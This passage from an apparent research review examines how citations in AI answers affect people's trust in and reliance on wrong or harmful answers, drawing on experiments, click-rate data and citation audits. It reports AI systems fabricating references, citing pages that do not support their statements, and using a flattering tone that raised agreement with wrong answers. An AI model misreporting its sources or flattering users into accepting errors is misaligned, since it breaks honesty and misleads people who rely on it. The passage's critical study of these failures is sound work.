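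The experiment was too small to rule out a harmful effect of the icons. Its reported statistics imply that about 1,044 people saw either source icons alone or no indicator. Dividing them evenly between the two versions, three topics, and right and wrong answers gives about 87 people who saw the wrong dose with icons and 87 who saw it without them. With groups of that size, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is roughly the advantage that scientists had over activists in O'Brien and colleagues' false stories. An experiment with one rating per person would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Li and Aral's.

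### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments. Effects in standard deviations are approximate.

| | Li and Aral | Ding and colleagues | Warren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Nine fixed queries on public affairs and health | Ten of each participant's own | One of three fixed questions |
| Form of citation | Links | Numbers | Icons in a screenshot |
| Access to the source | Could click | Could see the web address by hovering | None |
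| Trust scale | Average of five ratings, 1 to 7 | One rating, 1 to 10 | One rating, 1 to 5 |
| People with and without citations | 785 and 814 | About 200 and 110 | About 520 and 520 |
| Ratings per person | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Effect on trust | +0.09 points (0.07 standard deviations) | +0.41 points (0.17 standard deviations) | Not significant |

The results conflict less than they seem to. If citations raised trust by about 0.1 standard deviations, sampling error could explain why the estimates from Li and Aral and from Ding and colleagues differ from that figure, and Warren and colleagues would probably have found no significant effect.

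Some of the disagreement may still be real. A working link lets readers check the source, which is why citations raise trust according to the theory that trust means not monitoring. An icon in a screenshot doesn't let them check, but it may still suggest that the AI did some research. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said of links, "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research." If only that impression mattered, icons should raise trust about as much as links.

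The participants were also in different situations. Li and Aral warned participants at the start that some information might be fictitious, which could have made them more suspicious of everything, including the links. People in Ding and colleagues' study asked their own questions and may already have known many of the answers. They gave high ratings even without citations, which left limited room for an increase. In Warren and colleagues' study, participants saw a screenshot of a question they hadn't asked and didn't have to use the answer.

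The way an interface presents sources can also affect persuasion. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, compared four designs with 394 participants: an expandable list, cards that appeared on hover, a list at the foot of the answer and a sidebar. The design made little difference to how people perceived the system, but the sidebar changed their agreement with the claims more than the other designs did. A study that measures only trust could miss such an effect.

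More detail about sources can reduce trust. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a question-answering interface for research papers that splits each answer into claims and matches each claim to evidence in the papers. People trusted the AI less with this display than with ordinary citations, but relied on it just as much. Ordinary citations may raise trust partly because they show so little about whether the source supports the claim.

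### From an average to a harmful answer

None of these averages can show how citations affect trust in a harmful answer. For example, the average increase in trust would be 0.091 points if links raised trust by 0.10 points on eight of Li and Aral's topics and 0.02 on the ninth, but also if they raised it by 0.05 on eight topics and 0.42 on the ninth. These results are very different if mistakes on the ninth topic put people in hospital. Separate estimates for each topic could distinguish these two extremes but would still miss moderate differences, as the result for vaccines shows.

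Citations could have a larger or smaller effect on trust for dangerous topics than for others. People are warier of medical answers, which leaves more doubt for a citation to remove, as with the readers who doubted the activists in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. But wary readers may also discount anything an AI presents to support its own answer. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators were less effective for medical questions than for the others, although they found no significant interaction with topic for perceived accuracy.

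An average over right and wrong answers also doesn't show whether citations help readers tell them apart. If links add 0.1 points to both, readers trust good and bad advice slightly more but are no better at telling which is which. The benefit of trusting good advice more could outweigh the harm of trusting bad advice more when most answers are right, but not necessarily when following one wrong answer can be fatal.

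None of the experiments included accurate information that helps someone hurt others. Even if they had, the general public's trust ratings would be weak evidence of whether a link makes the few readers who intend harm more willing to try a method. Someone hoping a method works may respond to a link quite differently from someone rating a screenshot for a survey.

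## Whether citations lead people to accept wrong answers

People can rate an answer as trustworthy without relying on it. To measure reliance, researchers show participants a question and an AI's answer, then ask them to submit their own answer. The results of these experiments are more favorable to citations than trust ratings are, but the strongest evidence for them comes from links to pages that contradicted the AI's wrong answer.

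### Following a machine against the evidence

Later work on AI advice builds on a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick on automation bias, or overreliance on automated aids. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make mistakes, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

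Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for six more. Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, compared with 3% for students without it. Skitka calls these omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following 65% of the wrong instructions even though the instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

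The aid still improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They also underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. People can evidently doubt a machine and follow it anyway. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a similar result with professional pilots in a simulator. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although five other indicators were available. They later said that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire.

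An AI answer can cause both kinds of error. If it doesn't mention that two drugs interact, a reader may never think to ask, which is an omission error. A reader who takes a double dose of warfarin because the answer recommends it makes a commission error. The reader could check that recommendation against the cited page, much as the gauges offered a way to check, but the gauges were in plain view and the reader has to click to see the page.

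Skitka distinguishes two ways a commission error can happen. A person may act without looking at the other information, or may look at it and discount it. A citation can prevent the error only if the reader opens the cited page and believes it over the AI.

### Explanations and overreliance

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, review many experiments in which explanations made people more likely to follow an AI that was wrong. Designers of AI systems had once hoped that explanations would help people catch mistakes, since a bad explanation should expose a wrong answer. One probable reason for the opposite effect is that people take the presence of a well-written explanation as a sign of competence, without working through it.

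More recently, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared explanations directly with source text in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 Americans to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong in plausible ways, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada. Depending on their group, participants could consult the full article, three relevant paragraphs from it, or an AI-written explanation of the answer.

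Participants accepted 71.5% of the answers when they had the article, 64.7% with the paragraphs and 86.5% with the explanation. These figures combine right and wrong answers, but together with the published accuracy scores they imply that participants accepted about 26% of the wrong answers with the article, 19% with the paragraphs and 60% with the explanation.

The figure for explanations probably overstates the usual effect. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but they prompted that AI to justify the answer. Participants therefore had reason to think they were getting an independent second opinion. They rated the explanations no more trustworthy than other participants rated the article, but they trusted the AI's answers considerably more (5.4 versus 4.1 on a seven-point scale).

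The other two figures suggest how well people can catch errors when they check. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who seemed not to have opened the material, so nearly everyone in the analysis had looked at it. Although the participants' only task was to find errors, they still missed about a fifth to a quarter of them. Someone who opens a citation during a busy day is unlikely to do better.

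### Right and wrong answers with and without sources

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources together. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The questions were hard; in a pilot study, fewer than half of the participants answered each one correctly. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictitious AI system whose responses the researchers prepared in advance. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half had a paragraph of explanation, and half had three clickable links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, could open the links but not search the web, and was never told which answers were right.

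The table shows how often participants submitted Theta's answer as their own, and how confident they were in what they submitted.

| Theta's answer | Agreement without sources | Agreement with sources | Confidence without sources (1–7) | Confidence with sources (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% | 4.92 | 5.43 |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% | 5.47 | 5.61 |
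| Right, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% | 4.55 | 5.50 |
| Right, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% | 5.26 | 5.83 |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, except for three wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

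Sources, by contrast, lowered agreement with wrong answers and slightly raised agreement with right ones, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant. Participants who saw sources were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which an average trust rating cannot measure.

The drop of ten points for wrong answers without an explanation is the more reliable result, but people rarely get such answers because AI assistants nearly always explain themselves. For wrong answers with an explanation, the drop was 5.9 points, with a margin of error of about six points either way by a rough calculation. The sources roughly offset the increase in acceptance caused by the explanation, since participants accepted wrong answers with both about as often as wrong answers with neither (76.9% against 78.2%).

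But when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised participants' average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. They also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question (47.1% against 65.3%). People who read a source and rightly rejected Theta's answer could account for some of the extra confidence, but probably not all of it. If those who accepted the wrong answer had stayed at 4.92, those who rejected it would have had to average about 6.5, and many of them had not opened a source. Sources probably reduced the number of people who were wrong, but made those who were still wrong more confident. That could matter outside a quiz, because a person who is sure of an answer has less reason to ask a pharmacist about it.

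The study's design may slightly understate how much links protect people from accepting wrong answers. Everyone saw some answers with links and some without, so the missing links stood out. One participant called their absence "a red flag", and 29 people wrote that they had gone against Theta because of it. People who only see answers without links would not have this contrast, and might accept wrong ones more often than 78.2% of the time.

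### What the links led to

The links in this experiment were unusually good. Kim and colleagues asked the AI search engine Perplexity why each answer was correct, including the wrong ones, and picked three of its sources at random. All of the pages were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate even when the answer was not, so a participant who opened a link under a wrong answer would often find the right answer. Forty-five people wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer because it conflicted with the sources.

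When sources were available, participants opened one only about a quarter of the time. When Theta was wrong, participants agreed with it 63.0% of the time if they opened a source, 75.8% if they didn't, and 80.5% if no sources were provided. These figures combine answers with and without explanations. Some of the 12.8-point gap between those who opened a source and those who didn't probably arose because people who already doubted an answer were more likely to click.

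The experiment offers no sign that unopened links increased acceptance of wrong answers, even though they do seem to raise trust ratings. Agreement among people who didn't click was 75.8%. If unopened links made wrong answers more convincing, it should have been above 80.5%, especially since the doubters had chosen to click. The difference is small enough to be chance, and people who didn't click may also have been more inclined to guess.

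None of this evidence shows what happens when a source agrees with a wrong answer or when a link is dead. Kim and colleagues tested neither case, but they warn that junk sources or broken links could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Agreement is more worrying, because checking the source then makes things worse. In the hypothetical example earlier in this report, 20% of people would act on wrong advice without links, and 25% would do so with links they did not open. If the page backs up the advice and 40% of those who open it act on the advice, the citation raises the share of people who act by 5(1 − *c*) + 20*c*, or 5 + 15*c*, percentage points, where *c* is the share who open the page. The citation is harmful at every value of *c*, and the harm grows as more people check.

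The choice of questions also limits how widely the result applies. Readers can check a claim about Brazil's population by dividing one figure by another. Most people would find it much harder to check whether a page about blood thinners supports a particular dose for a particular patient.

### When a source seems to agree

Doctors are better able to judge a medical source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer chosen by an AI system called CORA, along with passages from the guidelines and textbooks it cited. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they kept or changed their own.

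CORA helped physicians overall. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But they sometimes relied on it too much. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 of these cases (92%) when they thought that none of the passages supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought that at least one did.

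The difference is very large and unlikely to be chance, even with so few decisions, but its cause is less clear. Chanda and colleagues did not control which passages seemed supportive. Physicians gave their verdicts after seeing CORA's answer, and one who was already wavering may have been more willing to read an ambiguous passage as support. They were told to keep the two judgments separate, but that is hard to do. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so in the 15 cases where a physician saw support and gave up a right answer, the physician might have given it up even without citations.

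The result is more informative because the researchers hid the titles of the guidelines and textbooks, so physicians could not defer to a famous name. Any influence the citations had came from their text, which the physicians had to judge before they could continue. Most of the experiments described so far concern readers who see a link and move on, whereas these physicians examined the evidence and may have been misled by it.

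Chanda and colleagues reason that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, so the physicians must have mistaken a passage on the right topic for proof. That is probably what happened in most cases, since guidelines and textbooks are usually reliable. But the reasoning holds only if every passage and the answer key were correct and up to date. Passages on the open web are wrong or outdated often enough that a careful reader could understand them correctly and still be misled.

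An experiment with the general public supports the same conclusion. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose answers contained working links. The chatbot was wrong half the time. Participants could use Google, other chatbots or anything else, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict or only partly fit. For the chatbot's wrong answer, they used the misleading answer that appeared most often in search results.

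Many participants accepted wrong answers even though they could check them. When the chatbot was wrong, people who visited more ordinary web pages were not significantly more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who opened a source did better. The most likely reason for the difference is the pages themselves, which would not help if they repeated the chatbot's mistake. Neither study assigned people to check or not to check, so the results could also reflect differences between people who chose to check and those who didn't.

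Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone. A version that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer, compared with a neutral version containing the same information. People who generally trusted chatbots more also agreed more with wrong answers. Because every answer had links, the experiment can't show whether the links themselves made people more or less likely to agree with wrong answers.

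### Irrelevant sources and stated uncertainty

Only one study, a very small one, has varied the relevance of a source and recorded whether people adopted the answer. In the workshop paper *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park (2025) gave six people trivia questions with answers from a chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a source that either supported it or was plainly unrelated, and some answers began with "I'm not sure".

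After checking the source, participants adopted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. The expression of doubt made them check more often. It also lowered adoption by 10 percentage points when the source was unrelated and by about 7 points when it matched. With only six participants, the difference between these two reductions is far too small to be meaningful.

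The published tables are also hard to reconcile. They imply that when participants did not check the source, they adopted about 62% of answers with a matching source and 99% of those with an unrelated one, even though they could not examine either source without clicking. Sohn and colleagues do not report adoption separately for right and wrong answers either. An unrelated source is a reason to distrust the citation, but the answer may still be correct, and rejecting a correct answer gains nothing. The pilot is too weak to support the idea that a brief admission of doubt could prompt people to look at the source, though this is plausible and easy to try.

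### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people notice when an assistant keeps getting things wrong. In the third, 420 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice from an AI on five of them. On the first four, the AI argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer. The researchers chose this fifth question from those the student had already answered correctly, and students' average confidence in these correct answers was 95%.

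Some students learned the correct answer after each round. Among those who had a conversation with the AI, 21% gave up their correct answer if the AI had been wrong four times before, compared with 67% if it had been right. Other students received no feedback, and the AI's record made no detectable difference to them. The AI persuaded 48% of them if it had always been wrong and 38% if it had always been right, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

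An earlier experiment gave no feedback and ended with a question the students were unsure about. On that question, the two assistants persuaded 89% and 90% of them. Afterwards, the students rated the assistant that had always been wrong as incorrect more often than the other, at 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale. As with the pilots and the fire warning, what people said about the machine did not match how they responded to its advice.

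Argument also mattered, since conversations in the third experiment persuaded 42% of students overall, while a one-line hint that only named an answer persuaded 17%. This fits the evidence that explanations increase overreliance, although here the AI was told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to make things up.

Jones and colleagues did not vary citations, but their results are relevant because, outside an experiment, opening a source is one of the few ways to get immediate feedback on an answer. A reader who sees that an answer contradicts its own source might be more careful with the assistant's next one. Ding and colleagues found no significant drop in trust ratings after people checked a citation, but clear proof of an error may affect trust more than a glance at a web address.

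Feedback can also make readers easier to mislead. In the third experiment, the students who were misled most easily were those who had seen the AI be right four times in a row. A person who occasionally opens a link and keeps finding that the source supports the answer could become less careful in the same way.

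## How often people check citations, and what they find

In experiments, people look at a source for roughly 10% to 28% of cited answers. On Google, they click on a source for about 1% of AI Overviews. Those who do look will often find that the source doesn't support the answer, but this doesn't necessarily mean the answer is wrong.

### Checking in experiments

Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever a participant moved the mouse over a citation number, which revealed the source's web address but none of its text. Participants did this for 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.77%. Kim and colleagues recorded clicks, and found that participants opened at least one link in 22% to 28% of trials, depending on whether the AI's answer was right and whether it included an explanation.

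The rate for clicks is higher than the rate for hovering, which is surprising because clicking takes more effort. The tasks probably explain the difference. Kim and colleagues' participants had to submit answers to hard questions chosen by someone else, while Ding and colleagues' participants only had to rate answers to their own questions.

Ouyang and Narechania recorded how often 12 students hovered over and clicked references while using nine assistants. They asked the students to judge each answer's accuracy and did not mention references. The highest rates, both for ChatGPT, were about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Twelve students are too few to show that one assistant's links attract more checks than another's, but these rates are low for people whose whole task was to judge accuracy. The students were mostly satisfied with the answers, with average ratings above 4 out of 5.

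A minority of people do most of the checking. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened one in all four trials that offered them. Those 45 people accounted for more than half of the trials in which a participant opened a source. In Ding and colleagues' study, 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one of their ten answers. If everyone had been equally likely to check, about 64% would have checked at least one.

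People may also check more than usual when they know researchers are watching. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people talked through their reasoning while they used ChatGPT. They clicked on sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. Checking also takes time. Online participants spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't.

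### Checking in everyday use

The best evidence on ordinary behavior comes from 900 American adults who let the Pew Research Center record their web browsing in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and they clicked on a source cited in the overview in just 1% of visits to those pages (Pew Research Center, *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 2025).

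The researchers inferred these clicks from browsing records. In April they ran the same searches again, collected up to three links from each overview, and checked whether the next page a person had visited matched one of them. This method misses clicks on links that weren't collected or had disappeared from the overview by April. It also overcounts, because a click on an ordinary result counted toward the overview if the same page appeared in both. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than 1%.

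Reading an ordinary search result is another way to check an overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% without one. They also ended their browsing session more often with an overview (26% against 16%). Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that both differences remained after they controlled for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. The data are observational, so they can't show that overviews caused people to stop looking. Some who stopped had probably asked something trivial and got what they needed.

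The 1% figure covers searches on every subject. People may well check more often when they ask about a drug dose, but Pew did not report health searches separately.

Wikipedia's readers rarely open its numbered references either. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) analyzed four weeks of logs from the English edition in spring 2019. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views and held the mouse over a footnote for more than a second in 1.4%. Nobody clicked on 93% of the 24 million cited web addresses during that period.

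Many of these clicks were probably not attempts to check a claim. Readers clicked on references more than twice as often in short articles (0.68%) as in long ones (0.27%) on similar topics. They also clicked more in lower-quality articles. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that people turn to references mainly when the article doesn't contain what they want to know. If the same is true of AI answers, a long answer that seems complete will get the fewest checks, even if it is wrong. Kim and colleagues' results weakly support this. When the AI was right, participants opened sources in 28.2% of trials without an explanation and 25.0% of trials with one, but the overall effect of explanations on clicking could be due to chance (*p* = 0.086).

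| Study | Situation | What counted as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Rating answers to one's own questions | Hovering over a citation number | 9.77% of cited answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Answering hard quiz questions | Opening at least one of three links | 22% to 28% of answers with links |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Judging accuracy in nine assistants | Hovering or clicking | At most about 22% (hovering) and 12% (clicking) |
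| Pew Research Center | Searching Google in daily life | Visiting one of the first three cited pages next | 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Reading Wikipedia | Clicking on a reference | 0.29% of page views |

All of these rates count a look at any source, but to catch a harmful claim, the reader has to open the source attached to that claim. Among the health overviews that Agnoli and colleagues collected, those that cited sources had 8.5 on average. A reader who opens one of eight links at random has a one in eight chance of opening the one for the harmful claim, so readers probably check that source at a rate well below those in the table.

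### What people say about checking

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified its answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did and 1.4% said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the AI's sources and reading what other people had said about the topic.

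These survey responses are compatible with very low click rates, because click rates are measured per answer rather than per person. Someone who opens a source for 1% of AI answers has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred answers, and can then truthfully say that they sometimes verify. The survey also covered methods that don't involve the AI's links, such as asking a friend. Some respondents may have exaggerated, since most people know they are supposed to check, but the survey can't show how many.

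Respondents seem to choose when to check: 58.5% said that they double-check to be sure of information for their own use, 52.2% before passing it on, and 38.9% when the subject is important or high-stakes. If people do check more when the stakes are high, citations offer more protection on dangerous topics than the average click rate implies. But people with urgent medical questions are often pressed for time, and one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that she probably wouldn't check a source if she were in a rush.

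Even people with a professional duty to check references often don't. In a survey of researchers reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 authors said they copied citation records into their papers without checking them. Of the 30 peer reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a reference of being fake. Yet 31 of 75 researchers who used AI said they came across invented references often or very often.

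### What the sources contain

Audits of citation support compare the statements in AI answers with the pages those answers cite. In an early audit from 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang found that the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of statements, according to *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). Assistants have changed a great deal since then.

Seo and colleagues' own audit is among the largest. They put 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten models with web search. They then collected the text of the cited pages and had another language model grade 761,495 citations. In 30.6% of cases, the model's statement did not faithfully reflect the cited page, usually because the page contained nothing like it and less often because of a subtler distortion. The researchers also judged that 27.1%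 of citations led to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. For most models, this share was nearly twice as high in fields such as medicine, law and finance as elsewhere.

Between 2.1% and 15.5% of links led to unreachable pages, depending on the model. One model cited an official American climate report on a government website that had closed months earlier.

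Two audits of Google's AI Overviews found very different rates of unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages failed to back up 11.03% of claims. No cited page mentioned the claim in 6.98% of cases, a cited page contradicted it in 2.66%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other in the remaining 1.39%. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages failed to support 43.3% of cited statements in health overviews. Of all statements in these overviews, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

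The difference probably comes partly from the grading rules. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page the overview cited, so a claim could pass even if the link beside it led to the wrong page. Agnoli and colleagues counted support only from the pages cited for each statement. They also used long, often complicated medical questions, while Xu and colleagues used trending searches. A reader who clicks the link next to a piece of health advice is making a check closer to the one Agnoli and colleagues made.

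A claim can be accurate even if the cited page doesn't support it. Xu and colleagues found that only 48.23% of claims about climate matched the cited pages, mainly because Google takes temperatures and forecasts from its own weather data instead of the pages' text. A person who checked such a forecast against the cited page would find no support for it and might reject accurate information.

### References written for health questions

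Chatbots can also list scientific references when asked. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 health questions worded to push the chatbots toward misinformation. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Half of the answers met this definition, and 20% were highly problematic.

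The chatbots supplied about 81% of the references that researchers requested, according to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*, but the references were poor. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that their median completeness score was 40% and that no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. Someone who tried to look up these references would often have failed, which could be a useful warning if it made them doubt the answer.

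However, the references came only from closed questions, most of which had a single correct answer. The published figures imply that the chatbots gave 40 highly problematic answers to open questions and only nine to closed ones. The audit therefore provides little evidence about the references that accompany the most problematic answers.

The chatbots were also old. The versions listed by Hedrih (2026) in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* include ChatGPT 3.5 from 2022. Newer models still fabricate references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that the share of fabricated references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoids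 fabrication but leaves readers with less to check.

### Whether a source exposes the mistake

None of these audits measured how often people who check a harmful answer's citations would discover that the answer is wrong. They are more likely to discover it if the model misreported a reliable page than if it accurately reported an unreliable one.

The models Seo and colleagues tested tended to avoid one of these problems better than the other. GPT-5 misreported its sources in 42.3% of citations, but only 8.0% of its sources were unsuitable. Anthropic's Claude Haiku misreported its sources in only 12.3% of citations, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. A reader who checks the citations may therefore be more likely to find a good page that contradicts a wrong answer from GPT-5 than one from Claude Haiku. This is uncertain, because the percentages cover right and wrong answers together.

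Readers may not be able to tell from an answer which kind of source is behind it. When Seo and colleagues asked ten models about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, and reported its information accurately. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations misreported the page.

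About a quarter of the unsupported claims in Xu and colleagues' audit conflicted with a cited page. Nearly two thirds were missing from the cited pages, which is harder for a reader to notice than a conflict.

### Displays that make checking easier

There is little experimental evidence on how to get people to check citations more often. Warren and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking research in which people engaged more with sources when the evidence was available within the page, for example behind a dropdown button. Their interviewees also preferred dropdowns to pop-up panels, and liked seeing an excerpt from the source because it saved them having to find the relevant passage.

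Ding and colleagues randomly assigned people to see one citation or five, and those who saw five were significantly more likely to check. Some of these checks may have been accidental, since a mouse is more likely to pass over five numbers than one.

Some ways of displaying sources probably discourage people from checking them. Chapekis and colleagues note that an AI Overview on a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". On Wikipedia, mobile readers clicked on references in 0.13% of page views, compared with 0.56% for desktop readers. Smaller screens may be part of the reason, but people may also use their phones for questions they care less about.

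Excerpts could encourage people to check citations and help them find mistakes. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people given three relevant paragraphs accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers than people given the full article. But those paragraphs were relevant by design. An assistant that picks its own excerpts might show a passage that seems to support a wrong answer, like the ones that misled physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study.

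### When checking outweighs the extra acceptance

A simple model combines the rate of checking with what people find. It is illustrative, and the acceptance rates in it are assumptions. Let *u*₀ be the share of people who accept a harmful answer without citations, and *u*₁ the share who accept it with citations if they find no fault. Let *c* be the chance that a person checks, and *d* the chance that checking exposes the fault. Assuming that people who find the fault reject the answer,

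acceptance with citations = *u*₁(1 − *cd*)

Suppose that 60% of people accept a harmful answer without citations. With citations, 66% of those who find no fault accept it, everyone who finds the fault rejects it, and half of all checks expose the fault. If 10% of people check, 62.7% accept the answer, so the citations do net harm. If 28% check, only 56.8% accept it, so the citations protect people. Citations make no difference when about 18% check. Ding and colleagues' hovering rate is below 18% and Kim and colleagues' clicking rates are above it, so whether citations appear harmful or protective depends on which experiment's rate is used.

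The table gives acceptance with citations for other values. Without citations, it is always 60%.

| People who check (*c*) | No checks expose the fault (*d* = 0) | A fifth do (*d* = 0.2) | Half do (*d* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.0% | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| 10% | 66.0% | 64.7% | 62.7% |
| 28% | 66.0% | 62.3% | 56.8% |
| 64% | 66.0% | 57.6% | 44.9% |

At the 1% rate that Pew observed, checking makes almost no difference. If 60% of people would accept a wrong answer without citations, and half of all checks exposed the fault, adding citations would do net harm if it raised acceptance above 60.3% among people who found no fault. The effect of citations therefore depends almost entirely on whether unopened links make a wrong answer more convincing. Trust ratings suggest that they might, slightly, but there was no sign of this in Kim and colleagues' quiz.

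The assumption that half of all checks expose the fault may be too optimistic. In Kim and colleagues' quiz, people who opened a source agreed with wrong answers less often than people who didn't. If checking caused this whole difference, only about 17% of checks exposed the fault (*d* ≈ 0.17), even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. At that rate, 54% of people would have to check to cancel out a rise in acceptance from 60% to 66%.

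Like the earlier example, the model doesn't account for people who check probably being more doubtful to begin with. If 28% of people check, and only 40% of them would have accepted the answer without checking, overall acceptance is 60.4% and the protection disappears.

Individuals can also differ widely from the average. In the example where half of checks expose the fault, someone who always checks has a 33% chance of accepting the answer, compared with 66% for someone who never opens a source, like most of Kim and colleagues' participants.

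If the source supports the harmful claim, *d* is close to zero, and acceptance stays at 66% however many people check.

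## Whether people act on harmful answers

Most people who ask an AI for personal advice say they follow it, even on serious matters. It is harder to establish whether they would follow harmful advice as readily, because researchers can't ethically let participants act on it. Instead, they mostly ask participants what they would do in an imagined situation.

None of the trials that measured intentions or actions compared answers with and without citations, but their results suggest how often an increase in belief would lead to action. Suppose that citations raise the share of people who accept a harmful answer from 60% to 62.7%, as in the earlier example in which 10% of people check. If half of those who accept the answer act on it, the share who act rises from 30% to about 31.4%. The true increase would probably be smaller, because the answer only just convinced the additional people who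 accept it.

### What people say they would do

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked people to imagine that they were patients. The journal NEJM AI later published the study as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them as well. Four physicians then graded the AI's answers, 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

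In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with answers, without knowing who had written the answers. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to follow the advice. The average was 4.00 for accurate AI answers, 3.85 for inaccurate ones and 3.68 for doctors' answers, and the differences were not statistically significant. On the conversion used earlier, a random rating of an accurate AI answer would be higher than a random rating of an inaccurate one only about 54% of the time.

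Shekar and colleagues conclude that people are willing to act on potentially harmful AI advice much as they would on a doctor's, which goes a little further than their data. An answer counted as low accuracy if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" accurate or worse, so many of these answers may have been vague or incomplete rather than dangerous. A study of 96 people could also miss a moderate difference, but if mistakes strongly put people off, the ratings should have shown it.

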